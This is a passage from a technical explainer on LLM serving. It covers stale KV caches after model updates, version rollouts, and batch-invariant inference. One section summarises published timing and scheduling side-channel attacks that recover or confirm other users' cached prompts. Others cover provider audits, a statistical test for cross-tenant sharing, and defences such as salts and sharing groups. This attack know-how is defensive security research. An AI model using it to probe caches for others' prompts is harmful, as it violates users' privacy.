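The stale and fresh scores differ by the sum of the v's. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so the scores differ by at most T.

The remaining step goes from scores to probabilities. The KL divergence equals the error from replacing the function log(Σ e^(z_i)) with its tangent at the fresh scores. The curvature of this function never exceeds 1/2, so the error is at most half of 1/2 times the squared distance:

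KL ≤ T²/4.

For a tolerance of 0.05, T² can be at most 0.2, so T can be at most about 0.447. Suppose three layers are stale and refreshing them in order changes the scores by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Then T is 0.50 and the bound is 0.0625, which is above the tolerance. Refreshing the first layer lowers T to 0.20 and the bound to 0.01. By a similar argument, the most likely token stays the same if T is less than half its lead over the runner-up. With T at 0.20, a lead of more than 0.40 is enough.

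A running server cannot use the bound, because calculating T requires the fresh scores that the operator wants to avoid computing. CacheReforge uses an estimate instead. It measures in advance how far the adapter's weights can move before each layer needs recomputing. Suppose the limit for one layer is 0.02. If the adapter has moved 0.015 since that layer's cache was last fresh, the server keeps the cache. If it has moved 0.022, the server recomputes from the updated layer up to this one.

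The estimate worked well on average, raising agreement with the fresh model on the most likely first token from 84.5% with stale caches to 94.0%. There is still no guarantee for any single request. The method also needs calibration for each model, kind of update and workload. It produces caches whose layers come from different versions, so in a shared tier these caches need their own label, as DroidSpeak's do.

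### LiveLoRA's exact migration

Huang and colleagues avoid the approximation by restricting what an update may change. With a LoRA adapter, a token's key is xW + (xB)A, the split that ForkKV uses between adapters. LiveLoRA allows adapters only in the model's last block, so every earlier layer is frozen and x is the same under all versions. For keys and values it also fixes B, so that an update changes only A. (Huang and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

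The server stores xW and xB for each token. When a new A arrives, the server multiplies the stored xB by the new A and adds the result to xW. Suppose xW is 1.0, as in the earlier toy case, xB is 4, and an update changes A from 0.10 to 0.15. The old key was 1.0 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.4, and the new key is 1.0 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.6, the same value a full recomputation would give. The server then runs the latest token through the last block again to get new scores. Apart from rounding, the resulting state is version-coherent.

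For one conversation of 8,192 tokens, the switch took 17 ms instead of 150 ms. For 32 such conversations, it took 66 ms instead of 4.5 seconds, a speed-up of about 69 times. This speed-up applies only to the delay between the arrival of an update and the new scores. When Huang and colleagues included the time spent generating text, LiveLoRA reduced the total time by 16% with an update every 32 tokens and by 4% with one every 128. Storing the extra vectors slows each token slightly, and beyond about 600 tokens between updates, this adds more time than the faster switch saves. An operator who releases an adapter once a week would have a shorter interruption but would not save computing time.

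Huang and colleagues established speed and correctness using random updates on one GPU, but they did not test whether an adapter confined to the last block can learn a useful task. The method does not work for existing adapters that cover many layers. For those, the server could store the input to the first adapted layer and recompute from that layer up. If the adapter starts in the first layer, the server would have to recompute every layer.

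LiveLoRA switches versions in an order that other systems could also use. The server first prepares the new cache and scores privately while the old version stays in place. It then takes a lock, checks that no conversation has grown since preparation began, and replaces the adapter, caches and scores together. If a conversation has grown, the server rejects the prepared update. If an error occurs before the replacement, the old version continues to run.

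### Weights that change during generation

Some training systems routinely change a model's weights while it is generating an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model generates sample answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The servers generating the answers then need the new weights, perhaps every few minutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with about 10,500 GPUs and over 100 million sample answers in four weeks.

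Interruptions cause significant delays at this scale. *When Shards Fly* (2026) reduced the time per update from about 7 seconds to between 1.0 and 1.3 seconds, including pausing, cancelling or draining requests, and restarting. Rebuilding the caches takes additional time, so several systems skip it.

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) loads new weights between two tokens and continues with the old cache. To test the effect, Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every training step of a 7-billion-parameter model. They then generated answers of up to 2,048 tokens, moving to the next checkpoint about every 64 tokens, and compared the resulting probabilities with those of the final checkpoint. At three stages of training, the probabilities diverged only slightly more with old caches than with recomputed ones. They therefore kept the old caches, since recomputing them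 would lower throughput.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, made the opposite choice for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes software. The model's sample runs last dozens of turns and can span several updates. They took 32 long runs at each of three points in training, cut them at about 32,000 tokens, and continued them with caches that were ten updates old. KL divergence from a recomputed cache averaged 0.00072. This is 5.7 times the *numerical floor*, the divergence that rounding alone causes when the same weights process the text in two pieces instead of one.

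The model has both attention and recurrent layers, and stale state from each contributed. Stale attention entries alone gave 0.00038, and stale recurrent states alone gave 0.00035. An operator of such a model therefore has to flush both kinds of state. *Arctic-SWE* discards all of this state after every update and reprocesses the history.

The two findings are compatible, because an effect can be several times larger than rounding error and still be small. The figure of 0.00072 is less than a twentieth of what Cao and colleagues measured after one adapter update, though the comparison is rough because the models and update sizes differ. Liu and colleagues changed several other things along with the caches, so recomputation may not be the reason their training results improved.

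Other systems differ in what they do with an unfinished answer:

| System | Unfinished answer after an update | Its KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL | Continues with the new weights | Kept |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) | Stops at a token and resumes with the new weights | Saved and reused |
| *Motif 3* (2026) | Continues with the new weights | Kept, but the trainer discards answers more than one update old |
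| Arctic-SWE | Continues with the new weights | Discarded and recomputed |
| DORA | Finishes with the weights it started with | Still valid |

DORA comes closest to a careful production rollout. It labels each prompt with a version and keeps several versions running at once, up to a fixed number. As an old version's answers finish, a scheduler moves the unfinished ones onto fewer servers and gives the freed servers to the newest version. The caches move with the answers, which is safe because the sending and receiving servers run the same version. Hu and colleagues report up to 2.12 times the throughput of a system that waits for every answer to finish before each update.

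### Why a release differs from a training step

The training results do not justify keeping stale caches when one release replaces another. A single training step changes the weights very little, but a release combines thousands of steps, often with new data. In the toy model, one step might change a weight from 0.25 to 0.2501 and the key from 1.0 to 1.0002, while a release may move the key to 1.1. Two rival versions in a trial can differ even more if their developers trained them for different behaviour. Song and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the adapters had opposite rules.

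Training can also correct for the mismatch. If the current weights give a token a probability of 0.3 and the server generated it with a probability of 0.2, the trainer multiplies that token's influence by 1.5. Because 0.2 is the probability the server used, the correction also covers the effect of a stale cache. *Motif 3* relies on such a correction. The correction happens only in training, so a bank's customer who uses the model receives the uncorrected answer.

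Stale state also lasts longer in production than in training. A training system drops the cache for an answer once the answer ends, but a shared tier may hold the bank's standing instructions for weeks and reuse them for thousands of customers. Errors matter more too, because each wrong answer about an overdraft fee goes to a customer, whereas training can tolerate a few odd samples among millions.

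Keeping a stale cache is therefore reasonable for closely spaced updates from one training run, if the operator has measured the divergence and limits the cache's age. For releases, the operator should drain the running requests or recompute their caches.

### The rollout, step by step

The safest rollout puts the new version on new servers, so that no process ever changes its weights.

1. Before starting any server, the operator adds the new checkpoint's hash to the cache key and gives the version its own namespace in every response cache. It also makes room in the shared tier for a second copy of the common prefixes.
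2. The new servers start with empty local caches beside the old ones. The operator sends the standing instructions through the new version once, so that it fills the tier with its own entries before customers arrive, and compares its answers with those of a server that cannot read the tier.
3. The router records a version for each conversation and sends every later turn to it. Without this record, a customer may reach the old version on one turn and the new one on the next. Correct keys would keep the state coherent, but both versions would have to process and store the conversation, and their answers might disagree.
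4. The router sends a small share of new conversations to the new version and raises the share in stages. Existing conversations stay where they are.
5. Once the new version takes all new conversations, the operator sets a closing date for the old pool. Old servers finish the answers they are generating, and conversations that continue past the date move as described below.
6. The old weights and cache entries stay available until the operator no longer expects to need them. It then stops the old processes and deletes their entries from the tier and the response caches.

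Some operators have too few GPUs for a second pool, so they load new weights into running servers. Before loading the weights, the server must stop accepting requests, finish or cancel the ones it has, and flush its GPU and host caches. It must also recompute the worker digest in its cache keys, which it normally does only at start-up. If it kept the old digest, it would store the new version's state under the old version's key, and any server still running the old version would load that state.

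If the keys cannot distinguish versions, the operator has to give each version a separate store or switch the shared tier off until the old pool has closed. Flushing the tier once is not enough, because the old servers keep writing to it throughout the rollout.

| Cache | New servers | New weights in a running server | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and host memory | Starts empty | Flush before loading the weights | Old servers keep theirs if they never stopped |
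| Shared tier | Keep old entries until the rollout is final | Change the digest before the first write | Delete the rejected version's entries |
| Transfers from prefill to decode servers | Pair only servers of the same version | Finish or cancel them first | Finish or cancel them first |
| Response and semantic caches | Use a new namespace | Use a new namespace | Delete the rejected version's answers |

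### Long conversations from the old version

Suppose a customer has been discussing a mortgage with the old version of a bank's assistant for an hour, and the conversation is 30,000 tokens long. The simplest policy is to leave the conversation on that version until it ends. If the old pool has to close before then, the best time to move the conversation is between turns, when no answer is in progress.

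The router then sends the new version the conversation's text but not its cache. The new version processes all 30,000 tokens again, which delays one reply. On the small model that Huang and colleagues tested, this would take a little under a second. The server can instead do the work while the customer is reading or typing. According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier system called LOCAL similarly schedules prefill before a new adapter goes live. Either way, the operator should move conversations a few at a time, since a hundred long prefills at once would slow everyone on the new servers.

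If an answer is still being generated at the deadline and the customer has seen none of it, the new version can start it again. If the customer has already seen part of it, the new version can process that part as text and continue, but the answer may then change direction in the middle. Extending the deadline is usually better.

A clean cache does not remove the old version's mistakes from the conversation text. If the old version wrongly output that the customer's mortgage has no early repayment charge, the new version receives that statement as part of the conversation and may repeat it. An operator replacing a version because it gave wrong advice should restart the affected conversations or insert a correction.

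### Going back

A rollback follows the same rules in the other direction, and it is quick if the old servers are still running.

1. The router sends all new conversations to the old version. Its cache entries are still valid.
2. Conversations that began on the rejected version move at their next turn, again as text only. If the fault is serious, the operator cancels the answers in progress instead of draining them.
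3. The operator deletes the rejected version's entries from the tier and its answers from the response caches. Correct keys already make the tier entries harmless to the old version, but they take up space. The stored answers are more urgent if the applications do not separate them by version, because customers would keep receiving them after the rollback.
4. A corrected release gets a new hash and a new name, so that it cannot load anything the deletion missed.

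If the operator finds that the two versions shared keys during the rollout, it cannot trust any entry written since the rollout began. Even entries from the old servers may build on the new version's state. The operator should flush the whole tier and the local caches of both pools, and accept slow first replies while they refill.

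## Deciding whose requests may share a cache

Correct keys ensure that every cache entry a server loads fits the version that reads it, but an entry can still reveal that someone else has sent the same text. The journalist with a copy of the redundancy letter gets a correct answer, but it starts early, which shows that the letter has already been submitted. An operator can separate versions by looking at its own configuration, but to separate people it has to decide who may learn that someone else has sent a text. Each added division between users reduces cache reuse.

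### What a fast answer reveals

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much sooner the first token arrives when a prompt's prefix is already cached, using vLLM with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100 GPU. For a prompt with a 2,119-token prefix, the first token took 149.6 ms with an empty cache and 32.8 ms with the prefix cached. A program that times its requests can detect this difference, though a person would hardly notice it.

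Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap grows with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs. A model with 0.5 billion parameters showed almost no gap. Heavy traffic also hides the gap, because requests then spend more time in the queue than the cache saves. An operator who tests for the leak at the busiest hour may therefore miss one that is easy to detect when traffic is light.

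Some services reveal cache hits without the need to time responses. Commercial APIs often report how many input tokens came from the cache, because those tokens cost less. Sun, Cai and colleagues relied on these counts in *KeyPooling* (2026). In one of their older sets of measurements, response times separated hits from misses little better than chance.

What an attacker can learn depends mostly on how much of the text she already has. The journalist has the whole letter and only wants to confirm that someone submitted it, which takes one request. Reconstructing an unknown text is far harder because vLLM matches whole blocks of 16 tokens. Addagada calculates that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens gives 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, candidates for one block.

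Many business prompts, however, are forms with a few blanks. If only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are at most 10⁸ candidates, and checking any one of them still takes a single request. Larger blocks protect free text from reconstruction, but they don't stop the journalist who already has the manager's letter from checking whether it is in the cache.

An attacker's own requests also change the cache she is testing. Her first request stores the letter there, so her second may get a fast answer only because of the first.

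### What the attacks achieved

*I Know What You Asked*, a February 2025 security conference paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes an attack based on the order in which a server answers requests. Under one of SGLang's scheduling policies, the server first handles the waiting requests that share the longest prefix with the cache. If an attacker sends several guesses together, the order of the answers shows which guess matched. The attack recovers one token at a time and works only while the victim's entries stay in memory.

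The researchers simulated a service with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 GPU. An attacker who knew a prompt's template recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases. One who knew the input recovered the template in 98% of cases, and one who knew neither succeeded in 95%. An attacker who knew the template could find a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

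An operator could remove this signal by serving requests in order of arrival, but cache hits would still be faster than misses. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this difference. The attacker first measures how the system's response times vary, then trains a classifier to recognise hits. For single tokens, the classifier was right 99% of the time and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits. Even this error rate matters when the attacker tests many candidates, because 100 wrong guesses would produce at least one false hit about a quarter of the time. The attack needed about 111 queries per token and recovered system prompts with 89% accuracy.

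Song, Pang and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache, which matches similar questions, so an attacker does not need the exact text. The attacker can ask about a topic and see whether the answer comes back at once. At GPTCache's default settings, the researchers distinguished cache hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy after one attempt and 95.4% after five.

These success rates come from controlled systems. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that the Early Bird token-recovery attack ran locally without network delays, used knowledge of the likely prompts, and cleared the cache between measurements. When they tried to extract prompts from commercial services, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Newer software has also made the attack harder. Addagada notes that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows single-token blocks,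 which token-by-token recovery requires on that engine.

The better-established danger is therefore that an attacker can confirm whether someone else has sent a text the attacker already knows. The attacker needs only one clear difference in response time between a long cache hit and a long miss, and Gu and colleagues found that difference at many providers.

### The audit of commercial services

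In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 API providers and detected prompt caching at eight. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), a customer's request could hit cache entries created by an unrelated customer. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared entries only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

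A negative timing result is weak evidence that users don't share a cache. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in response times. The reported counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. If DeepSeek had shared entries between users and reported no counts, the audit would have missed the sharing.

The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. Pennas and colleagues report that Anthropic later narrowed cache sharing from the organisation to the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. vLLM added its optional salt after a 2025 vulnerability report (CVE-2025-46570) about the timing leak.

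The scopes that providers documented in 2026 are narrower than what the audit found, but they still differ:

| Service | Who can share a cache | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation | Sun and colleagues |
| Anthropic, direct API | One workspace | Sun and colleagues |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One organisation | Sun and colleagues |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Pennas and colleagues |
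| Google Vertex AI | One project | Pennas and colleagues |
| vLLM, run by the operator | Everyone, unless the operator uses salts | Pennas and colleagues |

In every row, the boundary separates the provider's customers from one another, but not the people each customer serves. If the travel company calls OpenAI through one organisation, all its travellers share one cache. One traveller may then be able to test guesses about what another asked, even though the provider has kept its promise.

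How long a cache entry stays available also matters, because an attacker can exploit it only during that time. Pennas and colleagues give a lifetime of 5 to 60 minutes for OpenAI, while vLLM sets no limit. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that popular prefixes can therefore stay in vLLM's cache indefinitely.

### A test for sharing

An operator can use Gu and colleagues' method to test whether its own caches are separated as intended. The test requires two accounts that should not share a cache, in this case the bank's and the law firm's.

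To produce an expected hit, the bank's account sends a long random text. The law firm's account then sends a text with the same beginning and a different ending, and the operator records the time to first token. To produce a miss, the law firm's account sends a new random text. Each measurement uses fresh text, so no request can hit an entry left by an earlier measurement. The operator mixes the two kinds in random order so that a change in traffic doesn't affect only one of them.

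Suppose ten measurements of each kind give these times in milliseconds:

- Expected hits: 31, 33, 34, 35, 36, 38, 40, 41, 146, 152
- Misses: 139, 143, 145, 147, 148, 150, 151, 153, 155, 158

The two slow values among the expected hits could come from requests that reached a server without the entry. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of each set that was at least as fast as a given time, for every possible time. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. Here it is 0.8, because 8 of the 10 expected hits and none of the misses took 41 ms or less.

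If the accounts did not share a cache, both sets would come from the same distribution, and every ordering of the 20 times would be equally likely. With n measurements in each set and no ties, the probability of a difference of at least k/n in this direction is

p = C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here it is C(20, 2) / C(20, 10) = 190 / 184,756, or about 0.001.

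The operator must choose its *significance level*, the value below which it will report sharing, before it looks at the data. This level is also the false-alarm rate. At 0.01, an operator who tests 20 separate pairs of tenants every day would get a false alarm about every five days. Gu and colleagues used 10⁻⁸, and divided it further when they ran several tests on one service. Reaching 10⁻⁸ takes at least 15 measurements per set, because with ten, the lowest possible value, from perfect separation, is 1 / 184,756.

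The researchers timed 250 expected cache hits and 250 expected misses, using prompts of 5,000 tokens. With samples of that size, a difference of about 0.27 is enough for a single test to be significant. On Replicate, p was 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which the formula gives only when every expected hit is faster than every expected miss. Each test on the chat services cost at most $8.44.

A large p-value does not prove that the accounts are separate. With OpenAI's embedding model, the test detected sharing only after the first account had sent each text 25 times, probably because several servers had separate caches. The operator should also run the test within one account, where hits should occur. If the test misses those hits, it could also miss hits between accounts.

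When the API reports cached tokens, four requests can test for cache sharing in place of hundreds. In Sun and colleagues' method, the bank sends a new text, the law firm sends the same text, the bank repeats it, and the law firm sends an unrelated text. Cached-token counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 mean that the law firm read the bank's entry. Counts of 0, 0, 1,408 and 0 mean that the cache worked but the law firm did not reach the bank's entry that time. If the bank's repeat also returns 0, the result is inconclusive.

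### What full separation costs

The most reliable defence against other users is to give each user a separate cache, or a separate salt, which has the same effect on lookups. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep many of the benefits of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long matching prefixes.

How much reuse is lost by giving each user a separate cache depends on the service. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured reuse in three collections of prompts. In a set of multi-turn conversations, the reuse rate was 31% within a user's own requests and 9% between users. In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, the rates were 7% and 25%. In a set of prompts for many different tasks, they were 0% and 63%, so separate caches would have eliminated all reuse.

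In Chu and colleagues' tests, separating users' caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the 70-billion-parameter version. Separation also uses more memory, because every tenant stores its own copy of the same prefix.

Delaying cache hits until they look like misses would hide the timing difference without splitting the cache. The operator would still save GPU work, but users would lose the speed. Chu and colleagues note that miss times vary widely, so the delay has to match the slow ones. The delay also achieves nothing if the API reports cached tokens.

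### Salts and keyed hashes

vLLM puts a request's salt into the hash of the first block, and every later hash inherits it. The protection then depends on who chooses the salt. If a client can send any value it likes, a client that learns the bank's salt can join the bank's group.

Addagada's design, KVGov, therefore computes the salt on the server:

salt = HMAC_K(secret, tenant's identity),

where HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the key K. The identity comes from the login, so a client cannot choose it. In 1,000 simulated trials, this step alone stopped all three kinds of attack that Addagada modelled. The measurements on real hardware covered the leak but not the defence. The shared tier must also include the salt in its keys, or an attacker on another server can get around it.

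A salt at the start of the prompt prevents tenants from sharing any of the cache, even for harmless text. Addagada proposes adding the salt later, at the first block containing private text. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 ms, compared with 149.6 ms without sharing and 32.8 ms with full sharing. This preserves 93% of the time saved by full sharing, but the estimate falls to 63% with 1,500 shared tokens. vLLM's existing salt has no setting for this position, so an operator would have to modify the engine.

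The arrangement is safe only if the unsalted text is public or everyone who can reach it is allowed to know it. A company's confidential instructions are identical in all its requests, but if they are unsalted, another tenant with a leaked copy could test whether the company uses them.

Salts do not work for a semantic cache, which compares meanings, because two similar questions stay similar whatever value the operator attaches. Each group therefore needs its own section of the index. Song, Pang and colleagues suggest removing personal details before the comparison, which hides names and numbers but not the topic of a question. In an early test, this added about 4% to processing.

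### Sharing selectively

Two systems aim to recover more reuse without requiring the operator to mark public text. *SafeKV*, by Chu and colleagues, keeps every new entry private until its content has been checked. In the background, fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules cannot settle, and a larger one handles the rest. Entries that pass become available to other users. A monitor makes an entry private again if the pattern of access to it looks like probing.

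The researchers report up to 2.66 times the throughput of full separation, and up to 40.58% less overhead in time to first token. However, the method protects only what its detector recognises as sensitive. Pennas and colleagues, who built their own version because the original code was not public, found that it missed about 3% of the prompts with secrets. One missed prompt was "I pick up insulin weekly", which contains no name or number but reveals an illness. The detector could also miss the redundancy letter if the letter named nobody.

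*CacheSolidarity*, by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cache entry and ignores its content. When a second user reuses someone else's entries, the system flags the last entry they share. From then on, other users can reuse the cache up to the flagged entry, but not entries beyond it that someone else created.

Suppose a service puts the same instructions before every prompt. Once two users have shared those instructions, the last block of them carries a flag, so the journalist's request reuses the instructions but not the manager's letter. If the service adds no instructions, the letter starts the prompt and its blocks have no flag yet, so her first request hits them. The flag is added only after that hit, which is too late because she needed only one answer. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, secrets in the first block and correct first guesses, and estimate that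 the system protects 96% of prompts with secrets in four public datasets. That estimate assumes an attacker who guesses the secret with a language model, so it is weak evidence about one who already has the document.

On average, CacheSolidarity performed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. It reused up to 70% more of the cache than full separation did, and its checks added 0.007 ms per request. It was faster than the researchers' version of SafeKV, but in most of those tests SafeKV's detector ran on the same GPU as the model and competed with it. When the detector had its own GPU, the difference was much smaller.

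The system can also turn off its protection when heavy load hides the timing gap. An operator whose API reports cached tokens should disable this option, because users can still detect cache hits from the reported count under heavy load.

| Defence | Can another tenant confirm a known text? | Cost or remaining benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix cache | No | All reuse lost | Follows from the design |
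| Cache or salt per user | No | First token up to 38.9% later | Measured by Chu and colleagues |
| Salt after public text | Only the public part | Keeps about 93% of the time saved, with a long public part | Estimated by Addagada |
| SafeKV | Yes, if the detector misjudges the text | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Measured by Chu and colleagues |
| CacheSolidarity | Sometimes, on the first attempt | Within 5% to 10% of full sharing | Measured by Pennas and colleagues |
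| Delayed answers | Yes, if the API reports cached tokens | Users lose the faster start | Follows from the design |

Only separate caches or salts dependably protect documents that an outsider may already hold. Pennas and colleagues themselves recommend full separation where an operator needs complete protection. Selective sharing suits operators whose main worry is that someone could piece together unknown prompts.

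### Gateways that pool their customers

A provider's boundary can also fail to protect tenants when they reach the provider through another company. A *gateway*, or relay, gives its customers access to many models through one interface. Suppose the bank and the law firm use the same gateway. Each has its own key and bill, but the gateway forwards both sets of requests through its own account with the provider. The provider then places them in one cache, as its documentation describes. Sun and colleagues call this *key pooling*.

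None of the five open-source gateway programs examined (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) chose the provider account according to the customer by default. When two customers shared an account, all five let one read the other's cache entries, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. An operator can configure each program to give a customer a separate account.

On OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, the researchers looked at 28 popular models in one week of summer 2026. For 12 of them, which carried 33.7% of the token volume in the sample, one account could read another's cache entries on at least one route. Results were negative for one model and inconclusive for 11, and four models were not tested. These figures do not give the share of requests at risk, because a model can have several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

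A further comparison suggests that the shared account is the cause. On one OpenRouter route, all five trials showed cache sharing when the gateway supplied the provider account, and none did when each customer used its own provider key.

Sun and colleagues also recovered an unknown eight-word text through a commercial gateway. Each word came from a known list of four, and the recovery took 258 requests, including the controls. Attempts with eight candidates per word stopped early because some requests did not reach a server with the right cache entry. The result shows that reconstruction is possible on a live service, but not that it works for ordinary prose.

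A gateway often cannot give every customer a separate provider account. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and its customers cannot create extra organisations themselves. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more than 100 customers in one organisation has to put some of them in the same workspace.

The alternative is to derive a separate value for each customer, as KVGov does, and pass it to the provider with every request. Sun and colleagues tried this with NewAPI and OpenAI. One customer hit the other's cache entry in all three trials without the value and in none with it. With the value, each customer could still reuse its own entries. However, OpenAI offers the field for routing requests and does not promise that it controls access, so a change by OpenAI could remove the protection without notice.

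The value must also stay intact along the request's whole path. In Sub2API, one adapter (a component that translates requests for a provider) kept customers apart, but another did not. In a chain of two gateways, the inner one replaced the customer's value with its own, which grouped the customers together again. Retries and fallback routes can do the same, so a successful test of one route is weak evidence about the others.

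Full separation is expensive for coding assistants and similar tools, whose requests start with thousands of tokens of public instructions. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests that began with such instructions and calculated the charges at typical cache prices. Separating everything cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as full sharing, while separating only what followed the public instructions cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing. The shared part has to end with a complete cache block, because sharing a block that mixes public and private text would expose the private text.

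A customer that cannot check a gateway's settings can use its own provider key. With Anthropic's models, it can also leave caching off for confidential requests, because Anthropic caches only when the request includes an instruction to cache. This works only if the gateway does not add that instruction itself.

### Drawing the sharing groups

A *sharing group* is a set of requests that may read one another's cache entries. An operator can define its groups in this order:

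1. **Separate the model versions.** Complete cache keys already do this, whoever sends the request. Two departments that trust each other completely still cannot use each other's entries if they run different versions.
2. **Separate the tenants.** The server derives a salt from each tenant's login and ignores any salt the client sends. Tenants share private text only if both have agreed to it.
3. **Divide each tenant by sensitivity.** For each kind of data, the operator asks whether it would matter if one user learned that another had submitted a particular document. If it would, the salt should also include the department, the case or the individual user.
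4. **List the public text.** This includes published instructions and tool descriptions that never change between users. Names, dates, retrieved documents and anything else the application inserts count as private. If the engine cannot apply a salt partway through a prompt, the operator has to choose between separating everything and sharing everything within the group.
5. **Measure the reuse at stake.** If most reuse occurs within each user's own conversations, full separation costs little and is simpler than any selective scheme.
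6. **Follow the group to every cache.** The shared tier, the semantic cache and any gateway must all apply the same borders.
7. **Test each border from both sides.** The operator repeats the test after every change of engine, connector or route, at a quiet time of day.

For the tenants in the earlier examples, the groups could be:

| Text | Who may share its cache entries, on one model version |
|---|---|
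| Published instructions of a coding tool | All tenants |
| The bank's standing instructions | All the bank's customers |
| A bank customer's questions | That customer |
| A contract the law firm is reviewing | The lawyers on that case |
| The redundancy letter | The manager's human resources department |

The bank's customers can safely share a cache of the instructions because the bank's application puts the instructions before whatever a customer types, so a customer can't begin a prompt with a guess at them. A developer at the bank with direct access to the model could make such a guess, so developers' requests belong in a different group.

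Group membership also changes. If a lawyer leaves a case, the operator removes her from the group and gives the group a new salt. New requests then don't match the old cache entries, so the remaining lawyers wait once while the server processes the contract again.

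## Limiting the influence of requests in the same batch

Salts and sharing groups control which stored entries a request can read, but not which requests run together. If the bank and the law firm use adapters on one base model, the engine may compute the next token for a bank customer and for a lawyer in the same step. Neither request reads the other's state, but the lawyer's request can delay the customer's answer and can occasionally change it just by making the batch larger.

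A batch runs through one set of base weights, so requests to an old and a new checkpoint in separate processes never share one.

### How the batch size can change an answer

At each step, the engine stacks the token vectors of all running requests as the rows of a matrix and multiplies it by the weights. In exact arithmetic, each row's result would depend only on that row. But a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result.

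Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a customer asks the bank's assistant whether a fee applies. The score for "No" is 1.22. The score for "Yes" is the sum of a = 1.24, b = 10.0 and c = −10.0. The two possible orders give

(a + b) + c = 11.2 − 10.0 = 1.20, because 11.24 rounds to 11.2, and

a + (b + c) = 1.24 + 0 = 1.24.

With the first order, the model answers "No". With the second, it answers "Yes".

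The order of additions can change with the batch because GPU programs, called *kernels*, divide their work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with rows of four numbers. When the batch has one row, the kernel splits the row between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it has four rows, there are enough to keep both processors busy, so each processor adds whole rows from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The system can therefore add the numbers for the same request in a different order when it is busy than when it is quiet.

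Real differences are usually far smaller than in this example, because kernels commonly add intermediate results as 32-bit numbers, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). At most steps, the most likely token also leads the second most likely by more than a rounding error. But a single changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model generates each later token from the text before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers one request at a time and then again in changing batches. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched in sequence after it.

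No data pass between requests here, so an operator who compares answers has to distinguish this effect from contamination. The effect can also distort a trial release, because a new version with 1% of the traffic may run in much smaller batches than the old one. Some of the differences between their answers will then come from the batch size.

The effects of rounding can also persist after the batch ends, because the KV cache stores the rounded vectors and later requests reuse them. Even a correct cache hit can change the order of additions. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a prompt has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two parts separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without the cache, it would process all 128 tokens in four blocks.

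### Batch-invariant computation

That last example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025 with Horace He as main author. The article showed that varying answers are not mainly caused by GPU processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result, but changing the number of rows changed the result for the first row.

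His remedy was to make each kernel *batch-invariant*. Zhao and colleagues define this property for a kernel F and two batches X and X′, with n and m requests, as

x_i = x′_j ⟹ F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j.

If the same input appears in both batches, it must get the same output, whatever its position and whatever else is in the batch.

Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention in a transformer all add up many numbers. For the first two, the kernel can use one fixed way of dividing the work at every batch size. Attention is harder, because during decode a kernel often has to split a long KV cache among processors to keep them busy. With 1,000 cached tokens and four splits, it would normally assign 250 tokens to each. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each split instead of the number of splits, so it always divides these 1,000 tokens into three splits of 256 and one of 232.

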